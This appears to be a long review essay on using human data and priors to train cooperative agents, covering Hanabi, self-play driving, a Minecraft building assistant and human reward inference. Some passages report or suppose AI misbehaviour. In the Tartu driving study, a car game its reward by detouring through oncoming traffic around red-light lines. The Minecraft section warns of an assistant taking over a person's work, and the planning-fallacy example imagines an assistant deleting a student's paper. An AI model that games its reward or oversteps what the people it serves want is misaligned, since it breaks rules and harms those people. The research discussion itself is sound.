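A method that used no human data did best when little was available, but training with a clone did best with the full collection of games. It almost matched the 22.76 that the proxies scored with each other. That result probably overstates how well the method works, since its clone and the proxies learned from the same collection.

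Accuracy in predicting people was again a poor guide to joint results. The clone trained on the released games predicted human moves better than any other entry limited to those games, but it was the worst partner. The best response to a clone ranked second among those entries as a partner, but was one of the worst at prediction.

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, in 100 games per setting. In the two-player game, adding a written human prior (a description of the H-Group conventions) to its instructions raised its average score from 5.43 to 9.91, still below the specialized agents. In the three-player game, the description made little difference (14.62 points with it and 14.38 without), but the model beat every other entry limited to the released games. The researchers did not test off-belief learning in that game because they had no trained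 three-player agent.

Dizdarević and colleagues say that direct play with people is still needed to validate the proxies. Fukushima and Puphal trained their own clones on human games, and those clones kept the conventions that people share with off-belief agents but lost the distinctively human ones, such as the finesse. If the challenge's proxies have a similar gap, an agent could score well with them without understanding some of the hints that human players give.

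## Driving: how much human data a self-taught driver needs

Misreading someone's intention is more dangerous in driving than in Hanabi, because it can kill someone rather than just lose a few points. Drivers also have their own aims but follow shared conventions, such as which side to drive on, how much space to leave and who gives way. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes come from variants of zero-sum games, and driving probably isn't one.

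Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, warn that self-taught cars may not learn such conventions. Because each car trains only with copies of itself, it may, for example, drive much closer to others than human reaction times allow. Engineers can write the missing conventions into the reward, train the car to copy human drivers, or use self-play while keeping its behavior close to human driving.

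### GIGAFLOW: 1.6 billion kilometres without human recordings

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) presents GIGAFLOW, the largest test of a hand-designed reward. Copies of one neural network control up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in the same simulated town. In under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, the copies covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving.

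The finished driver beat the best earlier systems on three standard tests, scoring 94.7 against 88.3 on CARLA, 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan and 99.2 against 94.3 on Waymax. It collided in 187 of Waymax's 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of those collisions. Programs controlled the other cars, even in the tests that the researchers describe as taking place among human drivers. Those cars' starting positions came from recordings of human driving, as did their paths in Waymax. A simple formula set their speeds to keep a safe gap from the car ahead.

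In a longer simulation, GIGAFLOW's cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police, and one estimate for San Francisco is one crash every 24,800 km. The simulated figure isn't comparable to the human ones, because every other driver in the simulation was a copy of GIGAFLOW's driver that the researchers had set to put safety first.

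GIGAFLOW also drove somewhat like a person. On a Waymo test that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, it scored 0.62. Cars that never moved scored 0.50, the best imitation model in the comparison scored 0.66, and the human recordings scored 0.72. GIGAFLOW's speed was among the features that least resembled human driving.

### The human norms inside the reward

GIGAFLOW's nine reward terms carry its designers' opinions about driving:

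| Reward term | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching each point on the route |
| Collision | Not hitting anyone, especially at speed |
| Off-road | Staying on the road |
| Comfort | Avoiding hard braking, sharp turns and sudden changes in acceleration |
| Lane | Following the lane's direction and keeping near its centre |
| Speed | Making steady progress along the lane |
| Reversing | Driving forwards |
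| Stop line | Waiting at red lights |
| Time | Not dawdling, with no penalty while standing still |

Almost anyone would count collisions as bad driving. The other terms depend on more specific judgements, such as how much acceleration a passenger will tolerate. The engineers also limited red lights to ten seconds during training, because a long wait might have made running the light worthwhile.

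The lane term determines which side of the road cars use. The simulator's maps give each lane a direction, and the term rewards cars for following it. Training included mirror-image maps, so the same driver can handle both left-hand and right-hand traffic. Here the map supplies the local convention, which agents could not learn through self-play in the corridor game.

Other habits, such as taking turns where lanes merged, did emerge without a reward term of their own. The researchers also gave each driver different weights for many of the terms and hid those weights from the other drivers, much as HSP gave its simulated cooks private preferences. Some drivers ran red lights, and a few drove against traffic. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked for no reason. This variety taught the network not to rely on others driving well, but the designers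 had to think of each kind of bad driver.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) shows how easily a hand-written reward can go wrong. The researchers followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put the system in a real car. Of their two drivers, the one with fewer collisions hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did on the CARLA tests. But it scored only 17 to 29 points out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW, largely because it broke traffic rules, left its route or got stuck.

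Some of the traffic violations came directly from the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the car's lane, so the car sometimes drove around the line in the oncoming lane and avoided the penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest came from a difference between the simulator's definition of a violation and CARLA's.

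Training did not penalize running stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from the much more common yield signs. The car usually stopped only if another vehicle was coming. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations, it had no one to give way to, and in another 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place. The remaining 14% were dangerous. The car had learned much of the purpose of a stop sign from self-play, but not the rule that a driver must stop even at an empty junction.

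Sisask and colleagues used a network about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained it on only 57 years of simulated driving. More training might have fixed some of its faults, but would not have given it an incentive to obey a rule that the reward left out.

### Why copying drivers is not enough

The main weakness of imitation is that small errors compound. Suppose a cloned driver drifts slightly towards the kerb. Good human drivers rarely get into that position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the clone's next action is likely to be worse. If a clone has a 1% chance of making such an error at each step (an invented figure), its chance of making at least one in 80 steps is

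1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55.

At ten steps per second, that is only eight seconds of driving.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained a clone on 30 minutes of driving until it matched 97% to 99% of the recorded actions. In new scenes with replayed human traffic, it reached its destination only 44% of the time. It hit another vehicle in 14% of cases and left the road in 19%.

Cornelisse and colleagues found that SMART, an imitation model that predicts a vehicle's next short movement much as a language model predicts the next word, caused far fewer collisions when trained on more human driving. With 30 minutes of driving data, it caused a collision in 12.5% of test scenes. The rate fell to 6.9% with three hours, 3.3% with 30 hours and 1.6% with the full Waymo dataset, which contains about 52 days of driving. The developers had also trained the largest version by having it practise from situations it had got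 itself into.

Even that version collided 6.1% of the time when it controlled every vehicle in the scene. It had learned to fit into recorded traffic but had never trained with drivers who reacted to it.

### Anchoring self-play to human driving

HR-PPO, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced in 2024, trained cars by self-play in 200 recorded scenes. It rewarded them only for reaching their destinations and used a KL penalty to keep their behavior close to the weak clone's. Diplodocus had used the same general idea in Diplomacy.

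| In 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Pure self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| HR-PPO | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

Adding the anchor to self-play nearly halved collisions and helped more cars reach their destinations, but more cars also left the road. On new scenes, HR-PPO collided about as often as the clone but completed far more journeys. In a sample of videos, its cars kept more distance from others and anticipated them better than cars trained by pure self-play.

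The recordings were faulty. When the researchers replayed the actions they had inferred from the human data, cars left the road more than 12% of the time, partly because of sensor noise. HR-PPO learned to ignore many of these errors because a car that left the road could no longer earn the reward. A stronger penalty for departing from the human data preserved more of the errors.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small clone with a large imitation model that could see the whole scene. On a later version of the Waymo realism test, self-play scored 0.710 without an anchor, 0.716 with the HR-PPO method and 0.741 with SPACeR. The large imitation model scored 0.766, but SPACeR's driver was about 50 times smaller and 10 times faster, and had fewer collisions.

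The researchers also tried simply rewarding actions that the imitation model considered likely. This did not help, for a reason that follows from the definition of KL divergence:

KL(π‖τ) = −Σ π(a) log τ(a) − H(π).

H(π), the entropy of the policy, measures how varied its actions are. Rewarding likely actions reduces only the first term. If people turn left 60% of the time and right 40%, this reward is highest for an agent that always turns left. The entropy term rewards variety, so the full divergence reaches zero only when the agent also turns left 60% of the time. In one set of comparisons, realism was 0.70 with the task reward alone, 0.69 with an added reward for likely actions and 0.73 with the KL penalty instead.

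Even a poor anchor worked well. When Chang and colleagues used an imitation model that scored only 0.636 for realism as the anchor, the driver trained with it scored 0.732. Self-play apparently corrected the anchor's weaknesses while keeping its general style.

*TerraZero* (2026), which describes another self-taught driver, objects that HR-PPO ties cars to recorded behaviour instead of letting them explore freely beyond it. The off-road errors partly support this objection. But an anchored driver can become much better than its anchor, and unlimited exploration allows conventions to drift away from human ones.

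### Spiced self-play: adding half an hour of driving

Cornelisse and colleagues then asked how little human data an anchor needs. They call their method spiced self-play, because a small amount of data changes the behaviour of the whole system. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take 200 nine-second recordings of a Waymo car with an expert human at the wheel, which adds up to 30 minutes. They work out the driver's actions from the car's movements and train a clone, τ, to predict them.
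2. They freeze the clone and start a new policy, π, from random behaviour. Copies of π control all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the simulator.
3. Each copy earns +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward contains nothing about lanes, comfort or courtesy.
4. Over 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, training reduces

L(π) = L_PPO(π) + λ E[KL(τ‖π)], with λ = 0.075.

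L_PPO is the loss from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and reducing it raises the expected reward. E averages over the situations the copies encounter in self-play, so the penalty also applies in situations missing from the recordings. This order of τ and π, the reverse of SPACeR's, mainly penalizes neglecting things that people do. Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

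The researchers tested the drivers in 10,000 new scenes where every other road user followed a recording of human behavior. A collision counted as the driver's fault if its car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached destination without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
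| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. The clone trained on those 30 minutes drove poorly on its own, reaching its destination without incident only 37% of the time. But it mainly had to steer self-play towards human habits, like the few recorded actions in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game.

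The remaining at-fault collisions were also less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much each impact changed the car's speed. Serious injury becomes much more likely when that change exceeds 15 mph, and the share of at-fault collisions above that threshold fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Across the 10,000 scenes, severe collisions fell from a few dozen to about one. Minor bumps remained common, and more than half of the anchored driver's at-fault collisions still exceeded 5 mph.

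### Getting there a little later

Anchored cars waited for others more often, and the average episode lengthened from 3.8 seconds (38 steps) to 6.4 seconds (64 steps). The researchers relate this to satisficing, Simon's idea of settling for what is good enough. People want to arrive on time but rarely try to arrive as early as physically possible.

Cars trained by pure self-play hurry because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. Here each step of delay reduced the reward's value by 1%, so arriving after 38 steps was worth 0.99³⁸, or about 0.68, and arriving after 64 steps was worth about 0.53. The sparse reward gave cars no reason to accept that loss, but the KL penalty did, because people rarely drive so fast. The anchored agent still maximizes a total, so it satisfices only in the sense that its behaviour looks more relaxed.

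The car's driving became more humanlike mostly because of this change in pace. The average gap between the car's position and the recorded driver's fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the road, and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres across it.

### What the anchor costs

Ten minutes of data was too little, because it raised total collisions from 2.7% to 3.9% even though at-fault collisions fell. The 30-minute anchor raised the rate at which cars left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%, so the share of journeys without incident hardly changed. The main benefit was that fewer of the failures were collisions the car had caused, and far fewer were severe.

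Imitation also still produced more humanlike driving. SMART scored 0.755 for realism, compared with 0.725 for spiced self-play and 0.680 for pure self-play. Using more than 30 minutes of data did not raise the score for spiced self-play. But realism scores are an imperfect target. Chang and colleagues found that a car got a lower score on the Waymo test for driving safely straight ahead when the recorded driver had turned into a car park. If sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to crash, a simulated car can even score higher by crashing too.

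Spiced self-play had a smaller advantage over imitation in the hardest scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 test scenes where the car's path crossed the most other paths. Pure self-play caused collisions in 4.9% of runs, spiced self-play with at least 30 minutes of human data in 2.1% to 2.8%, and SMART, the full imitation model, in 2.7%. The researchers say that their method kept its lead on these scenes. It completed far more of the journeys than SMART, but its at-fault collision rate differed little.

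The system also used human data beyond the 30 minutes. Each training scene started with the real positions of recorded road users, and each one's destination was the place it had reached by the end of the recording. Training used up to 50,000 such scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. The driver with a 30-minute anchor caused collisions 14% of the time when trained on 10 scenes and 0.7% of the time when trained on 50,000. Maps and starting positions are much cheaper to collect than examples of good driving, and pure self-play used them too, but half an hour of data would not have been enough without them.

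### Why replayed traffic is a weak stand-in for people

The test is in some ways too hard because replayed traffic cannot react. It can also be too easy, because a replayed driver never gets confused, hesitates or swerves in response to an odd manoeuvre.

Replay also favours cars that behave like the person they replace. The recorded traffic left a gap for that person at a particular place and time, and it cannot react to a car that drives differently. An anchored car that keeps a similar pace is more likely to be in that gap than a faster car. Some of the anchor's benefit may therefore come from matching the recording rather than from coordinating better with people.

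The results also depend on how fault is defined. The rate of collisions not counted as at-fault is 0.6% for pure self-play and 1.3% for the 30-minute anchor. Many of these may be unavoidable rear-end crashes. But a real car can also cause a rear-end crash by braking unexpectedly, and the fault rule would not count that crash as the car's fault.

In the 200 hardest scenes, the researchers also tested with cars that could brake and followed a simple rule for keeping their distance. The anchor's advantage was much smaller than with replayed traffic, which suggests some caution. Pure self-play caused collisions in 3.8% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the 30-minute anchor and 3.6% for the three-hour one.

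Drivers trained directly against the recordings had the lowest at-fault rate, 0.2% to 0.3%, but they did worse than self-play agents when sharing the road with copies of themselves. Evidently, a driver can do well on the replay test by adapting to traffic that never reacts to it.

Chang and colleagues suggest using their human-like simulated drivers as test traffic because they can respond to the driver being tested, but these simulated drivers may share the imitation model's mistakes. Cornelisse and Vinitsky propose tests with people driving in virtual reality, which would include real human reactions without putting anyone in danger.

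### From simulation to the road

None of these experiments put a self-taught driver on a public road. Most also gave the driver exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses part of this problem by training a driver on simulated camera images instead.

Companies have begun to combine human driving data with self-play. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system for heavy trucks that starts from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. It then trains in self-play traffic, where engineers can make rare conflicts common, for example by telling 60% of the vehicles to change lanes at once. A separate safety layer checks each planned movement for collisions before the truck carries it out. PlusAI says the system's safety is "now moving beyond human capability", but gives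 no crash rates or road-test results to support this.

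## A Minecraft building assistant: inferring what a person wants

An assistant often has to infer the goal from what the person does, whereas a self-taught car is given its destination and a Hanabi team is aiming for 25 points. The assistant's prior about people therefore affects both how it interprets their actions and how it responds to them.

An assistance game is a formal description of this situation. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward,

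R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the current state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ is the goal. At the start only the person knows θ. The human policy π_H(a_H | s, θ) can depend on the goal, while the assistant's policy π_R(a_R | h) can depend only on h, the history of what both have done so far. Together they try to maximize the expected sum of rewards, averaged over the goals the person might have. Given a fixed model of the person, the assistant's task is to find a best response to it, as in Overcooked. But the Overcooked agents trained with tomato lovers still aimed for the official score, whereas here the person's hidden goal determines the score.

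### A house that only one player can see

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game where players build with blocks. Only the person sees a transparent blueprint of a house. The two of them build in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, with each location holding one of ten block types, including air. Placing or breaking a block earns +1 if it brings the structure closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it further away.

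There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. But the blueprints come from houses that people designed, so they have regular features such as walls and roofs. An assistant can dig a foundation while knowing little about the house, but it needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

The researchers first tried PPO, the algorithm behind spiced self-play in driving. It barely worked, probably because the assistant had to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time, from a very noisy reward. If a block has a probability q of being right, placing it earns

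q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

on average, which is negative unless q is above one half. A beginner's guesses are mostly wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

### Adding a person to the search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which can search ahead because it knows the rules and can score a finished game. An assistant does not know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct. The researchers therefore trained its network to predict both, in addition to AlphaZero's usual move probabilities and values. The assistant chooses an action as follows:

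1. The network reads the history. It gives a probability for each action the person might take next, and for each block type at every location in the finished house.
2. The search tries an assistant action, using nearly the same selection formula as AlphaGo Zero, and draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals. If the network is 80% sure that a location should hold oak, placing oak there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
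4. After many such simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

During training, the program can compare its predictions with the actual blueprint and the person's next action. This separates the problem of working out the goal from that of acting on it.

The table shows results on new houses, with a behavioural clone playing the human. "Human actions" counts only placing and breaking blocks.

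| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO assistant got an extra training signal for placing correct blocks, and it was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

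AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during play. In a separate test, a version that could not remember earlier steps contributed nothing useful, because it could not gather evidence about the goal over time.

### Eight models of the same builders

The assistant needs a simulated person to train with. To build one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half the sessions the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

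The researchers trained three clones, one on each half of the data and one on all of it. They then added search to each clone using piKL, the method from chess and Diplomacy that looks for good moves while staying close to human habits. Two other models learned to build houses for reward without using any recordings, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero.

Prediction error in the table is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to the person's actual action, so lower is better. The last three columns show how much of a house each model had finished when building alone.

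| Human model | Error, person alone | Error, person with assistant | After 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
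| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. The PPO model typically gave it a probability of about 1 in 200,000. The two reward-based models built much faster than people and in a very different way. The clones predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated, as they do in cloned drivers. With search added, the models predicted people's actions slightly less well but built at close to a human pace.

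That pace depended on how strongly the clone constrained the search. The piKL model trained on all the sessions finished 60% of a house in five minutes under a weak constraint, much more than people did, but only 36% under a strong one. The researchers therefore chose a setting in between.

They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, and the reward-based models produced the worst. So the model that predicted the next action most accurately was not the best training partner. But six of the eight simulated people in these tests came from the same recordings, which may have favoured assistants trained with similar models.

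### Understanding a person and copying one

An assistant can use a model of people to predict what a person will do and infer their goal from their actions, or it can copy the model's behaviour. If someone is building the left wall of a house, an assistant that copies them will work on the same wall, while one that understands the plan can start on the roof.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. One learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprint hidden. It took over when it was confident about the person's next action, much like code autocomplete. The other was then trained further on recordings of the experienced helper. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and companies use a similar step to turn language models into assistants.

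With the chosen piKL model as the human, building without an assistant took 245 human actions. The autocomplete assistant reduced this to 240, the fine-tuned one to 241 and AssistanceZero to 179. AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, and the other two built less than 3% each. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, so better data might have narrowed the gap, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings.

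Sixteen people then took part in a study. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the fine-tuned assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test).

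Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred that the whole row was wrong and removed the others.

This is good evidence that the assistant could help real people, though the study was small and did not test assistants trained with the other seven human models. The task was also unusually clear because participants had an exact blueprint. The researchers had assigned the blueprints, so they could learn how people act when they want a particular house. Outside an experiment, an assistant can usually observe only what people do, without being told their goal.

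### When a habit looks like a preference

To infer a goal from actions, an assistant needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The standard one is noisily rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(b)).

Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they choose the best action almost every time. The model assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

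Suppose someone building a wall chooses oak nine times in ten and stone once. With β = 1, the model implies that

Q(oak) − Q(stone) = log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2.

The assistant concludes that the person clearly prefers oak and finishes the wall with it. But perhaps oak is simply the first item in the toolbar, and this person would pick it 95% of the time if both materials were equally good. The habit acts like the anchor policy in chess, so the person's choices follow τ(a) exp(β·Q(a)) instead. The odds of choosing oak are then

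9 = (0.95 / 0.05) × exp(Q(oak) − Q(stone)),

which gives a difference of log(9/19), or about −0.75. The person actually prefers stone, and would choose it more often without the habit. Watching for longer does not correct the mistake. If the person chooses oak 900 times in 1,000, the assistant reaches the same wrong conclusion with more confidence.

An assistant can make a similar mistake when it misjudges which options a person could consider. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who cannot properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages. A robot that does not realize this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the choice as evidence for the opposite of what the shopper wants.

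### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The oak example has many solutions. For example, if habit alone would produce oak 90% of the time, the person is indifferent between the materials. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is completely general. They described a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

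Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The oak builder might, for instance:

- want nothing at all and act purely by reflex;
- want to do exactly what they are doing, and do it perfectly;
- hate everything they do, and always choose what they like least.

All three explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so observation can't rule any of them out. Without further assumptions, an assistant can't choose a safe compromise either, because whatever it does, there is some possible reward function for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

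Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The strange explanations above contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a line or so, so simplicity can't be used to tell a person's real wants from their exact opposite.

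A realistic explanation is probably longer because it must also describe the person's biases. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture that the researchers support with examples, but they prove their results on the strange explanations for any reasonable programming language. Asking people which of their choices were mistakes does not fully solve the problem, because their answers can change with trivial details such as the order of the questions.

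Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share such assumptions. This argument for some human priors is strong because it applies however much data or computing power a system has. The assumptions could still be simple. For example, assuming that people usually have some success in getting what they want rules out the possibility that the builder hates everything they do.

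### Trying to learn the biases

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make few assumptions about human biases. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, which is a common bias called the planning fallacy. An assistant that instead attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

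The researchers trained a neural network to learn how a person plans, and then used it to infer what that person wanted. They tested it on 12 simulated people moving around small grids with rewards in certain squares. One was a perfect planner, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The score is the reward an assistant could earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the best possible reward.

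| What the network learned or assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned how people plan from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Started by assuming perfect planning, then adjusted to the person | 86.4% |
| Learned planning and goals together, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. With the perfect planner, for example, exact calculations scored 98.1%, while the network that had learned from known goals scored 86.9%.

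Their detailed results are more favourable to learning than that. For the six people without noise, an exact method that assumed perfect planning averaged about 96%, compared with 87% for the network that had learned from known goals. For the six noisy people, the exact method averaged only 48% and the network 92%. An exact method that allowed for noise might have done better, but the comparison did not include one.

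The network with no starting assumption shows that a system can predict what someone will do while learning almost nothing about what they want. When the researchers moved the walls in the grids, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started by assuming perfect planning. Yet the goals it inferred were almost useless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

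### How accurate does the human model need to be?

No model of people will be perfect, so an assistant's designers need to know how much harm a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred goal. But their proof relies on a contrived case in which the person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the assistant happens to observe.

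The encouraging result applies when behaviour responds smoothly to what people want. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead them to switch to vanilla. Let θ\* be the true goal, θ̂ the inferred one, π\* the person's actual policy and π̂ the assumed one. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\*‖π̂)],

where c is larger when changes in the goal affect behaviour more sharply. If a better human model halves the KL divergence, the upper limit on the squared error also halves.

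The researchers tested this with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an assistant that assumed near-perfect play could misjudge where they were trying to land. The error in the inferred landing position fell as the researchers moved the assistant's assumed model of the players closer to a clone of how they actually played.

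This supports work on better human models, but the setting was simple. The goal was a single number, whereas a Minecraft house involves hundreds of blocks. The experiment also used the clone as the true human, so the correct model was available. The proof assumes that the right human model would identify a unique goal, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) found that assuming a person is noisily rational can be worse than learning nothing from their behaviour. This fits the later result by Hong and colleagues, since a systematically biased person may be far from noisily rational. In many cases, recognizing the right kind of bias improved the inference considerably, even if the assistant misjudged how strong the bias was.

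Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than perfect behaviour can, if the assistant knows the bias. If someone always chooses the better of two options, an observer learns which one they prefer but not by how much. A noisily rational person with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time if it is worth one point more, and 98% of the time if it is worth four points more. An observer can therefore infer how strong the preference is from how often the person picks the worse option.

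Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers with four different sets of preferences, including how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they preferred, but those who planned only three steps ahead overtook recklessly if they cared enough about speed. An observer with the correct model learned almost nothing from the far-sighted drivers, while the short-sighted ones taught it about as much as narrowing four possibilities down to two. The researchers suggested training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they had not tried this with real people.

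### Centaur: predicting choices without explaining them

More recent models predict human decisions across many tasks. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

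Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices made by people outside its training data, compared with about 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur beat those specialized models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's behavior well in some new settings, including a familiar task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships and a set of logic problems unlike anything in its extra training.

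According to *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, much of Centaur's advantage over specialized models comes from patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Centaur beat those models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks when it could not see earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people better than the specialized models on all four tasks. When they left only the choices, it beat those models on two. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns instead of understanding the instructions, although it predicted people significantly better with the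 original text.

The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. The text after it still described a participant who did not always press J, so a good predictor of that participant should have ignored the instruction. The tests without instructions are more troubling. An assistant that expects someone to press a button because they have just pressed it five times may be right, but it has learned nothing about why they are pressing it.

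Two other critiques are broader. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a general model of behaviour, but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs cannot show that a system produces them the way people do. An assistant may not need to think like a person, but it needs to separate what people want from their habits and mistakes, which it can't do by predicting behaviour accurately alone.

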